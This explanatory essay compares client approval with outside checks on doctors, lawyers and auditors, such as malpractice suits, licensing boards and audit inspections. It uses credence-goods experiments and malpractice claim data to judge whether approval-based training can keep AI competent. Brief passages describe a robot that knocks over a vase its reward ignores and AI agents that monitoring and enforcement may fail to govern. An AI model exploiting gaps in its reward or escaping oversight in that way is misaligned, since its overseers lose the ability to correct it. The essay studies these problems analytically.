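# Malpractice suits, licensing boards and duties to courts: checks on professionals beyond client approval

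## Who judges professional work besides the client

Doctors, lawyers and auditors sell expert judgement to people who mostly lack it. A patient picks a surgeon, a defendant picks a lawyer, a company picks an audit firm, and each can go elsewhere next time. Client approval, meaning satisfaction shown by hiring, paying, returning, recommending or rating, therefore strongly influences who gets work.

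Outside checks are the people, bodies and rules that hold professional work to some standard other than whether the client is pleased. An injured patient can bring a malpractice suit, a claim that the doctor did harm by working below the standard of care, the level of skill and diligence the law requires of a competent member of the profession. A licensing board, the public body that grants the right to practise, can restrict or withdraw that right. Hospital doctors examine one another's cases, inspectors reopen auditors' files, and judges punish lawyers who mislead them.

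How much professionals' competence depends on these outside checks matters to a dispute about AI. Developers train AI models partly on human approval. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well. Human experts are an encouraging precedent for such training if client approval is enough to keep them competent, but a much weaker one if their competence depends mostly on outside checks.

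### The argument from professionals, and the reply

Clients choose and keep professionals whose work they cannot fully judge, yet those professionals set bones, win appeals and find errors in accounts. The hopeful argument is that approval from a poorly informed judge can therefore bring out real work, and that it may do the same for a machine. *Approval directed agents* describes the purest case of a machine guided by approval, an agent named Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating a human named Hugh would give each possible action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

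Jan Leike comes close to the hopeful argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 defence of OpenAI's plans. He argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and lists "most jobs" among his examples. A company can't put as much effort into judging an employee's work as the employee puts into doing it. If the company's less thorough judgement carried no information, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped them would do just as well. Leike claims only that employers see enough of an employee's performance to make these decisions usefully, not that they see it perfectly.

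An employer, though, watches the same person for years and sees the results of the work, while a patient may meet a surgeon only once and is unconscious during the operation. Leike himself acknowledges that low-quality goods often flood the market when buyers find a product hard to evaluate and governments regulate it lightly. His example is nutritional supplements, which may lack the advertised ingredients or contain contaminants that only a laboratory can detect. His best numbers also come from experts judging other experts. Committees reviewing papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, agreed on acceptance 77% of the time, after perhaps 12 hours of reviewing for a paper that took over 1,000 hours to write. This is good evidence that judging work can take much less time than producing it, but because the judges were peers, it supports an outside check and is weak evidence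 about clients' ability to judge.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old who inherits a fortune or a kingdom and must hire people to manage it. He doubts that the child does worse on average by hiring cleverer people. Economists who study agency problems (conflicts between a person who delegates a task and the agent who carries it out) typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, and still find that they extract only modest gains. Hanson says that anyone who thinks AI will be different should explain why.

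Those economists mostly assume that somebody will enforce the contract, which is the point the other side wants to discuss. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector, Richard, took the throne from him. One case doesn't establish an average, and advisers have overthrown many adult kings too. But Edward had no court that could help him, whereas an heir today can sue their solicitor for dishonesty.

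In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a robot and a human worker, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. The worker walks around it, though her contract doesn't cover vases, because she knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose her job, earn a bad name or feel ashamed. She reads an unwritten term into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that all contracts have such gaps and that courts and shared norms fill them. They conjecture that any robust method of aligning AI will need some equivalent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also draws the parallel between an incomplete contract and an incomplete reward.

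The example also applies to the professions. A patient's agreement with a surgeon contains almost nothing about how to operate, and the standard of care supplies what is missing. But the example cannot show how much each influence matters. The worker is imaginary, and her reasons for behaving well range from money damages to guilt, so a reader may credit either the courts or her upbringing.

People can also be motivated by approval when no one is watching. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* traces much of human morality and self-image to an inner drive that its author calls "Approval Reward". On this account, a surgeon may work carefully on a sleeping patient partly because she cares what people she respects would think of her. This is a kind of approval, but not client approval. The author still expects future AIs to be ruthless.

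Both sides can accept that clients get competent work from professionals they cannot judge, and that courts and licensing boards also check that work. How much worse the work would be without each check remains an empirical question.

### Work that the buyer cannot judge

Economists call what these professionals sell a "credence good", a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni added to an older classification in 1973. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality reliably even after receiving it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that later authors used the term in two ways. Some mean that the buyer sees the result but never learns whether a different service was the right one. Others mean any quality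 that is expensive to check after purchase, such as whether a farmer grew food organically. The professions mostly raise the first difficulty, but auditing also has a good deal of the second.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Had the patient agreed, his teeth would have been sound afterward and he might have thought well of the dentist. In law, a client who loses usually cannot tell whether the lawyer or the case was weak, and a client who wins may have won despite the lawyer's poor work. In auditing, a clean opinion on honest accounts looks the same whether the auditor tested the figures or merely signed, so no one has a reason to question the audit unless the accounts turn out to be false.

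The dentists illustrate overtreatment, which is more service than the client needs. Undertreatment is too little service to solve the problem, and overcharging is billing for work that the seller never did. Clients are most likely to notice undertreatment, because the tooth still hurts, but they can be grateful for overtreatment.

The gap in knowledge is also the usual reason for imposing a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully and to put another person's interests ahead of one's own. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that if doctors owed no such duty, an unscrupulous one could talk a patient into costly treatments that do no good, and nobody could expect the patient to know better. Erickson adds that conversational AI systems currently owe their users no fiduciary duty.

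### The outside checks

The checks differ in who starts them, which matters at least as much as who decides the outcome. The table shows their usual form in the United States.

| Check | Who starts the process | Who judges | By what standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice suit | The client or the client's family | A judge or jury, after hearing expert witnesses | The standard of care | Damages, which an insurer usually pays |
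| Licensing board case | Usually a client who complains; sometimes a court, hospital or employer | Board members, many of them from the profession | The licensing statute and the profession's rules | Reprimand, fine, limits on practice, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Peer review in a hospital | The hospital or colleagues, after a bad outcome or as routine | Doctors in the same field | Accepted practice in that field | Retraining, supervision, loss of the right to treat patients there |
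| Audit inspection | The inspector, who chooses which audits to open | The inspector's own staff | Auditing standards | Critical findings, and fines if an enforcement case follows |
| Claim for breach of fiduciary duty | The client | A court | Loyalty and care towards the client | Damages or repayment of fees |
| Duty of candor to the court | The judge or the opposing side | The judge, and sometimes the bar authority afterwards | No misleading the court, even to help the client | Sanctions from the judge, professional discipline |

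A malpractice court judges a doctor's care by what *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians and AI tools, describes as professionally established standards of skill, care and diligence, not by whether the patient liked the doctor. The patient could not have applied that standard alone, so the suit adds expertise, but only after the care has been given and only if the patient sues. A patient who received poor care and went home content will never sue or write to the licensing board, and most board cases begin with such a complaint. Both checks apply expert standards, but to the extent that they depend on an unhappy client, they miss poor work that the client doesn't notice.

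Audit inspectors and judges can act without waiting for a client to complain, which matters because clients can benefit from bad work. A company with shaky accounts may be delighted with an auditor who ignores the problems, since the losses fall on investors. A litigant may be equally delighted with a lawyer who misleads the judge. A check that relied on such clients to complain would hardly ever begin. A peer review committee can also open a case on its own, though a patient's complaint may be what draws its attention.

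### What the threat of a penalty amounts to

Deterrence is the effect of an expected penalty on conduct. General deterrence comes from the threat alone and can affect every member of a profession, while specific deterrence affects professionals who have already been penalized or accused. Researchers can look for specific deterrence by comparing a doctor's work before and after a lawsuit. To find general deterrence, they have to compare places or periods in which the threat differed.

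The size of the threat, for a given fault, is a product:

expected penalty = chance that someone notices × chance that someone pursues it × chance that the judge upholds it × cost to the professional personally

Each chance is conditional on the one before. Noticing a fault is the hard part with a credence good. In a malpractice suit, that depends largely on the patient; in an audit inspection, on whether the inspector opens that file and reads the right page; in court, the opposing lawyer is paid to look. Many people who notice a fault do not pursue it. American malpractice lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they have little reason to take small claims. If a case is pursued, a court or board still has to agree that the work was faulty, often after hearing experts who contradict each other.

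The final factor is how much of the penalty falls on the professional, which can be far less than the total damages. Insurers pay most malpractice damages. A hospital may also be liable for its staff under vicarious liability, which *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) separates from the physician's own negligence. The doctor still faces lost time, worry, harm to their reputation and perhaps a higher premium. Insurance can't spare a doctor a suspension, so a licensing case that ends in one may hurt more than a large damages award.

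Suppose, using invented numbers, that patients notice one fault in five, pursue one in ten of those, and win three in ten of the cases they pursue. The chance of a penalty is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6%. If losing costs the doctor $50,000 personally, the expected penalty is $300 per fault. A doctor motivated only by this penalty would skip any precaution that cost more than $300 per fault prevented.

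Even $300 overstates the incentive if careful doctors also face claims. The incentive to take care is the expected penalty for faulty work minus the expected penalty for sound work. If sound work carries an expected penalty of $100, the incentive is only $200.

The formula also helps in interpreting experiments. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability raised efficiency far more than letting buyers verify what they had received. But liability in that experiment meant that sellers could not provide too little, so every chance in the formula was in effect 1. No court or licensing board is nearly that reliable. Even under this rule, sellers could still overtreat and overcharge.

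Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail when an AI agent makes decisions that nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

### Effects that the product leaves out

A check can be useful even when the expected penalty is small. A licensing board acts largely before any fault occurs, by refusing people who have not trained or cannot pass the examinations. Those people never treat a patient, so nobody has to notice or pursue their mistakes afterwards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that many professional statutes attach duties to a registered human being and let a firm provide the service only through that person. Such statutes make no provision for an AI system that drafts or advises.

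These checks also set standards that professionals learn even if they never face a judge or an inspector. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) gives a current example from American law. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, partners and supervising lawyers must ensure that their juniors and assistants meet professional obligations. Several state authorities now also expect lawyers to understand, before using generative AI for a client, that it can fabricate material. Law firms therefore have reason to write policies and train staff, even if no client ever complains.

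*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about AI systems that explain their recommendations. All ten worried that doctors would rely on such a system without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One drew on malpractice law to argue that whoever audits the AI should know the medical literature better than the doctor who questions it. The study was small and did not measure the care patients received. Still, these doctors were applying the legal standard to a tool that was new to them, so general deterrence seems to have become a habit of thought.

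Habits formed in response to legal risk may not serve patients. In *It's still 100% on me*, one physician wondered whether noticing an error in a drug-recommendation tool would mean being responsible for it, and concluded, "That's not my job." The researchers found that worry about liability discouraged physicians from engaging with the tool, and with other clinicians through it, even where doing so might have improved care across the institution.

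## What client judgement secures by itself

To find out what client approval can secure alone, researchers need a market without courts, licences or inspectors, but few professions work in one. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from laboratory experiments, and the more realistic evidence comes from places where outside checks are weak.

### A market for repairs, played by students

In Dulleck and colleagues' credence-goods experiment, students played buyers and sellers for small sums of money. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and he didn't know which. The seller posted prices for a minor and a major treatment, and the buyer decided whether to trade. If he did, the seller learned which problem the buyer had, then chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge. Either treatment fixed a minor problem, but only the major treatment fixed a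 major one. Four buyers and four sellers played together for 16 rounds.

A fixed problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major treatment 6. If they didn't trade, each got 1.6 points.

Suppose the seller posts prices of 6 and 8, the most common pair in the basic version of the game, and the buyer accepts. If his problem is major, an honest seller provides the major treatment and charges 8, and both earn 2 points. A dishonest seller provides the minor treatment and still charges 8, so she earns 6 points and the buyer, whose problem remains, loses 8. If the problem is minor, an honest seller charges 6 and both earn 4. A dishonest one charges 8 for the same work, so she earns 6 and the buyer earns 2.

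Over many rounds, a buyer would gain an average of 3 points with an entirely honest seller and lose an average of 3 with an entirely dishonest one. If he expects dishonesty, he should stay out of the market, which earns him 1.6 points. Economic theory predicts that all buyers will stay out and the market will collapse.

Dulleck and colleagues then changed the rules. Under liability, the seller could no longer provide too little treatment. In the round above, she would have to give the major treatment for the major problem. She could still overcharge for a minor one, but the buyer would end up with 2 points either way, which beats 1.6. Under verifiability, she could no longer bill for a treatment she hadn't provided. This doesn't help much at prices of 6 and 8, because she earns 4 points by giving the minor treatment for a major problem and billing 6, but only 2 by giving the major treatment.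 In theory, sellers will reassure buyers by choosing prices that make both treatments equally profitable, such as 6 and 10, but they did so only about 4% of the time.

Two further changes gave buyers more power. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers and remember how each had treated them before. With competition, they could choose among four sellers. The table gives the results for all 16 combinations. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with major problems who got the minor treatment, and overtreatment is the share with minor problems who got the major one. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trading that the players achieved, so 0% would mean they did no better than if nobody had traded.

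| Rule for sellers | Buyers' position | Trade | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither power | 45% | 53% | 6% | 18% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 6% | 27% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 8% | 13% |
| None | Both powers | 85% | 64% | 10% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Neither power | 50% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
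| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| Verifiability | Both powers | 93% | 36% | 19% | 46% |
| Liability | Neither power | 82% | Impossible | 3% | 84% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | Impossible | 8% | 72% |
| Liability | Competition | 99% | Impossible | 6% | 92% |
| Liability | Both powers | 98% | Impossible | 13% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | Neither power | 82% | Impossible | 3% | 81% |
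| Liability and verifiability | Reputation | 76% | Impossible | 7% | 71% |
| Liability and verifiability | Competition | 98% | Impossible | 12% | 88% |
| Liability and verifiability | Both powers | 99% | Impossible | 9% | 93% |

The fourth row comes closest to client approval alone. Buyers could remember sellers, compare them and walk away, and no rule bound the sellers. Buyers traded almost twice as often as in the anonymous market, yet sellers undertreated 64% of those with major problems. Buyers averaged 0.94 points a round, less than they would have earned by never trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even harm buyers by making them too trusting.

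Buyers could tell from their scores when a treatment had failed. In the anonymous markets without liability, they traded in only 32% of rounds after being undertreated, compared with 57% after adequate treatment. But a seller who always gave the minor treatment was exposed only when the problem was major. Her other customers had their problems fixed and had no reason to suspect her.

An earlier game by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran supports this explanation. Every buyer in it needed high quality, so they could always detect cheating, and reputation had a large effect. The verifiability rows also show that client judgement improved the work when clients had more information. When buyers could see which treatment they had received, having both powers cut undertreatment from 60% to 36%, though overtreatment rose from 5% to 19%.

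In the anonymous market with no rules, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while a similar share always gave the minor treatment and charged the higher price. Neither client approval nor an outside check explains why the first group was honest. Both sides of the dispute about professionals should therefore be more careful, since some good work would probably continue if either were removed.

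### Liability that never fails

The software always enforced liability, which no real court can do, so malpractice suits may achieve far less. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, who reviewed 15 years of research on credence goods, explain why liability is hard to enforce perfectly. Many diseases have no adequate treatment, and good treatment sometimes fails by chance, so a bad result doesn't prove bad work. A patient may know she is still in pain but be unable to prove it to a court. A repaired car may break down again for an unrelated reason, and a long guarantee may encourage the owner to drive it carelessly.

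Even perfect liability raised prices in the anonymous market, from an average of 7.08 points to 7.77. Dulleck and colleagues also gave their sellers a perfect diagnosis. A real doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and can be sued for undertreatment has a reason to overtreat.

Liability's advantage in the laboratory does seem robust, however. In a follow-up study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved as the standard model of selfishness predicts. Others were generous or spiteful, or cared about earning more or less than the buyer. Under verifiability, a spiteful seller can still harm a customer at little or no cost to herself, which may be why verifiability worked so badly. Liability rules out undertreatment whatever the seller's motives.

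### Repeat business in garages and dental surgeries

In the original experiment, buyers knew only their own history with a seller, whereas real clients can ask their neighbours. Later experiments gave buyers public information about sellers' past conduct, but according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, this did not reliably reduce fraud. In one of these experiments, undertreatment and overcharging were more common when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Under price competition, customers were more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them, and lower prices made a good reputation less valuable.

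The economist Henry Schneider tested whether concern for reputation improves mechanics' work. An undercover customer told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and told others that he was leaving town. More than half of the repairs in the study were unnecessary, and Schneider found no sign that the prospect of repeat business improved the work. It lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37%, though. Mechanics who wanted the customer back apparently competed on the fee because customers can judge it much more easily than a repair.

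Competition between real sellers gives mixed results. German garages with more rivals within ten kilometres were less likely to cheat, but in the Swiss dental experiment, the number of dentists nearby made no difference to overtreatment. The patient also told some dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for another dentist's advice. Those dentists recommended unnecessary treatment in 27% of visits, compared with 29% when he didn't mention it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Second opinions reduced overtreatment in the laboratory, so the threat of one may still work on real sellers if it is more convincing than an upload to a website.

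Clients also judge less carefully when somebody else pays. Athenian taxi drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would reimburse the fare, compared with 20% of other passengers. Computer repair shops in Austria raised their bills by more than 80% when they learned an insurer would cover the cost. Insurers pay for much medical care, so patients may put less pressure on doctors' prices than the paying buyers in the laboratory put on sellers.

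### The same doctors in two clinics

The best evidence for client judgement comes from rural India. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016), in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery*, sent trained actors to clinics as patients. The researchers had chosen the symptoms, so they knew what a competent doctor should ask and prescribe, and could judge the care in a way an ordinary patient could not.

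Most of the private providers had no medical qualifications, but they completed more of the checklist of appropriate questions and examinations than public providers did, and recommended correct treatment equally often. The two groups differed in both training and incentives, so a more useful comparison is of the same doctors working in both a public clinic and a private practice. They did better in their private practices on every measure of quality.

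These doctors had the same knowledge in both places, so training can't explain the gap. A private patient pays the doctor and can go elsewhere next time, and this need for client approval seems to have made the doctors try harder. Working conditions may have differed too. If public clinics were more crowded, for example, that would explain some of the difference.

Private providers who completed more of the checklist and gave correct treatment charged more, but so did those who gave unnecessary treatments. Patients apparently paid for thoroughness without being able to tell which parts of it were useful. Similarly, in the laboratory, buyers who could verify what they received and choose their seller got less undertreatment but more overtreatment.

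The Indian study is good evidence that even uninformed clients secure something. But it compares paying patients with a public system that demanded little of its doctors, so it doesn't show whether paying patients would hold doctors to as high a standard as a functioning court or inspectorate would. Care that is better than a weak public clinic's may also still not be good.

### Star ratings and measured quality

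Online ratings record client approval directly, and patients use them. *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction*, a 2020 study of 212,933 providers, cites a Mayo Clinic survey of 1,000 surgical patients in which 75% said they would choose a doctor based on ratings alone and 88% said they would avoid one. If ratings reflect clinical skill, they could direct many patients to better doctors.

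Daskivich, Houman and colleagues (2017), in *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality*, compared specialists' ratings on five websites with measures of their clinical performance and with the opinions of colleagues. The study covered 78 doctors from eight specialties, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality study shows*. Average ratings did not correlate strongly with specialty-specific performance scores, or with scores from primary care doctors or administrators. Depending on the website, between 5% and 32% of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings. If ratings were unrelated to performance, the figure would be about 25%.

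The sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. A quarter of the 78 doctors is about 20, and 5% of that group is one doctor. But the websites agreed with one another, which random noise would not produce. Healthcare Dive quotes the researchers' suggestion that the ratings "jointly measure a latent construct that is unrelated to performance." Patients seem to be judging something real, and it may be the doctor's manner. Some sites ask patients how far they trust the doctor's decisions, how well the doctor listens and explains, and whether the doctor spends enough time with them. Patients can answer these questions well, and the answers matter to them, but a kind, attentive surgeon may still operate badly.

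A much larger comparison, *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018), had more mixed results. It covered 223,715 reviews of 41,104 doctors in ten large American cities. Of these doctors, 1,142 appeared in "America's Top Doctors", a list based on review by other physicians. Patients rated listed and unlisted doctors about the same overall, but the ratings differed in family medicine, allergy, internal medicine and paediatrics, so an average across the profession can hide differences between fields. The list is also a rough measure of skill, since doctors may admire a colleague for research or simply know the name.

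*Data Quality Issues With Physician-Rating Websites*, a 2020 systematic review, points out that common clinical measures such as readmission rates reflect the process of care more than the skill of one doctor, and that patients struggle to find or understand them. Patients use ratings instead, but they may give a low rating to a doctor who provided the best available treatment.

These American studies also cover doctors who already face licensing boards, hospitals and courts. If those checks keep out the least competent people, the remaining doctors will differ less in skill, and patients will find it harder to rank them. Ratings might do better at separating trained doctors from impostors. So the weak correlations show that patients add little when sorting doctors who have already passed other checks, but not what patients would achieve without those checks.

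### Clients who can judge

Client approval should be more informative when the client can see the result, and sometimes a public body makes the result visible. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* (Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues, 2016) lists five American states, including California and New York, that publish a death rate for every cardiac surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A patient there can choose a surgeon by results without understanding surgery, but that choice depends on someone outside the relationship counting the deaths and adjusting the rates.

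Knowledgeable clients also seem to get better treatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite Swiss research in which an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, so some of the extra operations may have been necessary. Field experiments can control for such differences. In one described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, researchers took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. Drivers took both groups of visitors on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. Overcharging rose from 6% to 22% when the passenger seemed not to know the tariff system. Indian insurance agents gave better advice to customers who appeared to understand the products.

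A little knowledge can fail to help clients, or even harm them. Customers who took a computer to a German repair shop and offered a correct guess about the fault paid about the same as customers who offered no guess. Those who guessed wrong paid about twice as much.

A referring colleague can judge a professional's work better than any of these customers can. A family doctor who sends many patients to the same surgeon can compare how they recover, knows which complications are normal, and can send the next patient to someone else. A company's in-house lawyers can read a brief before paying for it. Surgeons and law firms that depend on such people for work have reason to satisfy people who can assess it, so the view that approval secures good work is most plausible here. But the family doctor is not the client. She influences who gets hired, as a client's approval does, while using professional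 knowledge, as a peer reviewer would.

Expertise also helps only if the person choosing a professional wants good work. A company with shaky accounts may not want a rigorous auditor, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar reason to favour lenient pollution auditors.

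## Malpractice suits and whether they improve care

An injured patient, unlike a company with shaky accounts, has good reason to want bad work exposed, and malpractice law lets her sue the doctor. If the threat of a suit makes doctors more careful, it also protects patients who never sue.

### What the patient must prove

*How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) describes a Florida claim in which an emergency doctor diagnosed a migraine and sent the patient home. About nine days later, the patient turned out to have bleeding in the brain. To win damages in such a case, a patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, the four elements listed in a review of research on malpractice law, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026).

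Duty is usually easy to prove, because a doctor who takes on a patient owes that patient care. Breach means the doctor failed to meet professional standards. A wrong diagnosis doesn't establish a breach, since a competent doctor might also have taken those symptoms for a migraine. Causation means the breach caused the injury. If the bleeding began after the visit, or if earlier treatment would not have helped, the claim fails even if the examination was careless. The patient must also have suffered damage that a court can compensate, such as disability or lost earnings.

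These requirements leave a lot of bad work unpunished. A doctor could skip the same examination for a hundred headache patients, and if by luck none were harmed, none would have a claim. The same luck protected dishonest sellers in the laboratory market for repairs.

A jury can't tell from its own experience whether a competent doctor would have ordered a brain scan, so the patient normally needs an expert witness. Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, analyses the newest American statement of the rules, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Medical Malpractice*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements as non-binding guidance for courts. Under this one, a qualified expert must testify that the doctor breached the standard of care, unless the doctor admits it or the mistake is obvious to a layperson. The defence calls its own experts,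 and the jury chooses between them. The Restatement's drafters acknowledge that doctors generally find experts more easily than the patients suing them do.

### A standard borrowed from the profession

For much of the twentieth century, American courts asked experts what doctors in good standing ordinarily did, and treated that custom as the standard of care. Most other industries were not allowed to set their own standard this way. In 1932, a court ruled for the owners of two barges that the tug *T.J. Hooper* had lost in a storm because the tug carried no working equipment for receiving weather warnings. As *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* explains, the case established that the law can require a reasonable precaution even if an industry has not universally adopted it.

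The Washington Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey*. An ophthalmologist had not tested a young patient for glaucoma, which is rare before 40, and she lost her eyesight. Other ophthalmologists didn't test patients that age, but the court still found him negligent. The Restatement rejects this approach. In its hypothetical case with similar facts, the patient loses after offering a common-sense argument about costs and benefits but no expert testimony.

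The Restatement gives custom less weight. It judges doctors by what similar professionals regard as competent, so a doctor can no longer avoid liability by following a practice that most colleagues share but consider poor. Some courts have not gone that far, and New York's highest court still calls customary practice the "touchstone". Even under the new test, a doctor can defend a method that only a respectable minority of the profession accepts. In one of the Restatement's examples, a surgeon uses an older tourniquet technique that, according to the patient's expert, damages nerves. The surgeon isn't liable as long as a respectable minority of competent doctors still uses it.

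Nikolic objects that the Restatement leaves unclear what should happen when strong evidence counts against a method that respectable doctors still accept. He wants professional acceptance to protect a doctor only if the evidence can justify it. Published practice guidelines don't fully solve the problem because, under the Restatement, a doctor may win by showing that they followed an authoritative guideline, but a patient can't prove a breach merely by showing that the doctor departed from one. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, a 2025 reply to critics of this rule, stresses that guidelines are not conclusive even for the defence.

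A malpractice court has power that the medical profession lacks, but it relies on the profession for its medical knowledge, so it is less independent of the profession than it appears. It can penalize a doctor who falls behind her colleagues, but it can do little about a mistake that nearly all of them make, and may even reinforce it. If enough doctors order a needless scan to protect themselves from lawsuits, the scan becomes customary, and the next doctor who omits it looks careless.

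### Suing a lawyer

A client who sues a lawyer for malpractice has to prove the same four elements, but causation is often much harder to show. Suppose a lawyer misses the deadline for filing a claim worth $100,000. The breach is obvious, but the client has lost nothing if the claim would have failed anyway. She must show that without the mistake she would probably have won, or at least done better. The court therefore has to try the original claim as part of the malpractice suit, with her former lawyer arguing that it would have failed.

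If a client's original claim had a 40% chance of winning $100,000, an American court will usually award her nothing, because she would probably have lost. The chance was still worth something, and English courts can compensate a client for losing it. In many American states, criminal defendants also cannot recover from their defence lawyer until they have overturned the conviction or proved their innocence.

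These rules make some faults much riskier for lawyers than others. A missed deadline can be shown from the documents, and the client can at least argue about what the lost claim was worth. A dull cross-examination or a badly chosen argument may do as much damage, but the client would have to show that a better performance would have changed the result. Malpractice suits therefore cannot, in practice, enforce much of the skill that distinguishes a good trial lawyer from a mediocre one.

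### From injury to payment

An injured patient who wants to make a claim must first find a lawyer willing to take the case. The lawyer asks an independent medical examiner whether the case has grounds, then contacts the hospital and the doctor, who inform the insurer. In Carroll and colleagues' data on Florida emergency doctors, insurers were notified an average of 15 months after the injury, and cases took more than two further years to close. The patient's lawyer, the insurer and the hospital's risk managers negotiate a settlement. The doctor sometimes attends these talks but rarely takes part.

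Doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, because nearly all American doctors carry malpractice insurance. Insurers have traditionally set premiums for a whole group rather than according to each doctor's record, so a careless doctor can cost the same to insure as a careful colleague. Hospitals usually pay the premiums for the doctors who work in them.

Most cases never reach a jury. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, only 15% of which had gone to a verdict. Trained doctors read each file and judged whether a medical error had injured the patient. The table compares the 889 claims in which they found an error with the 515 in which they found an injury but no error.

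| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received a payment | 73% | 28% |
| Average payment, among paid claims | $521,560 | $313,205 |
| Case went to a verdict | 10% | 23% |
| Patient won, among cases with a verdict | 43% | 9% |
| Average time from injury to filing | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

The system sorted these claims by merit fairly well. Insurers and courts paid for 19% of the injuries where reviewers saw little or no evidence of error, and the share rose steadily to 84% when an error was virtually certain. Weak claims were also more likely to reach trial, where patients usually lost. But the system was slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and for every dollar paid to patients, the two sides spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other overheads.

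The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have made them more likely to find errors in the paid claims. Second reviewers often disagreed with the first about whether a missed or late diagnosis was an error. The match between merit and payment may therefore be somewhat weaker than it looks.

Studdert and colleagues could only study patients who had made a claim. To learn how many injured patients file claims, researchers had to start from hospital records. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), reporting part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, took a random sample of 31,429 patients whom New York hospitals had treated in 1984 and matched their records with malpractice claims from across the state. Doctors reviewing the records identified 280 patients injured through negligence, eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, Localio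 and colleagues estimated that 1.53% of patients injured through negligence filed a claim, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

In the same study, Localio and colleagues estimated that New York had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims that year, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. Most of the claims in the sample concerned something other than an injury that the reviewers considered negligent, so the two totals cover largely different patients. The ratio therefore does not mean that about one negligent injury in eight led to a claim.

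### The expected penalty, with real numbers

With these figures, it's possible to estimate the expected penalty for a negligent injury. The New York figure of 1.53% combines the chance that someone notices the fault with the chance that someone pursues it. Most claims never reach a judge, so the 73% payment rate for error claims can stand in for the chance of being upheld:

0.0153 × 0.73 ≈ 0.011

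About 1.1% of negligent injuries would end in a payment. At an average payment of $521,560, that is roughly $5,800 per negligent injury. The estimate is rough because the two studies cover different places and decades, and an "error" is not quite the same as negligence. The average payment is probably high, since severe injuries dominated Studdert and colleagues' sample. The claim rate is also uncertain, and using the top of its confidence interval would raise the estimate to about $12,000.

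The insurer pays nearly all of that money, so the doctor's own expected loss is far smaller. Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate that a claim takes up 2.7 to 5 days of a doctor's working time, win or lose. With a 1.53% chance of a claim, the expected loss is 20 to 37 minutes per negligent injury, assuming eight-hour days. Worry and damage to reputation may matter much more. If a doctor would pay $50,000 to avoid being accused, that adds about $770 to the expected loss per negligent injury. A doctor who thought only of these losses would have little reason to spend an extra hour preventing an injury.

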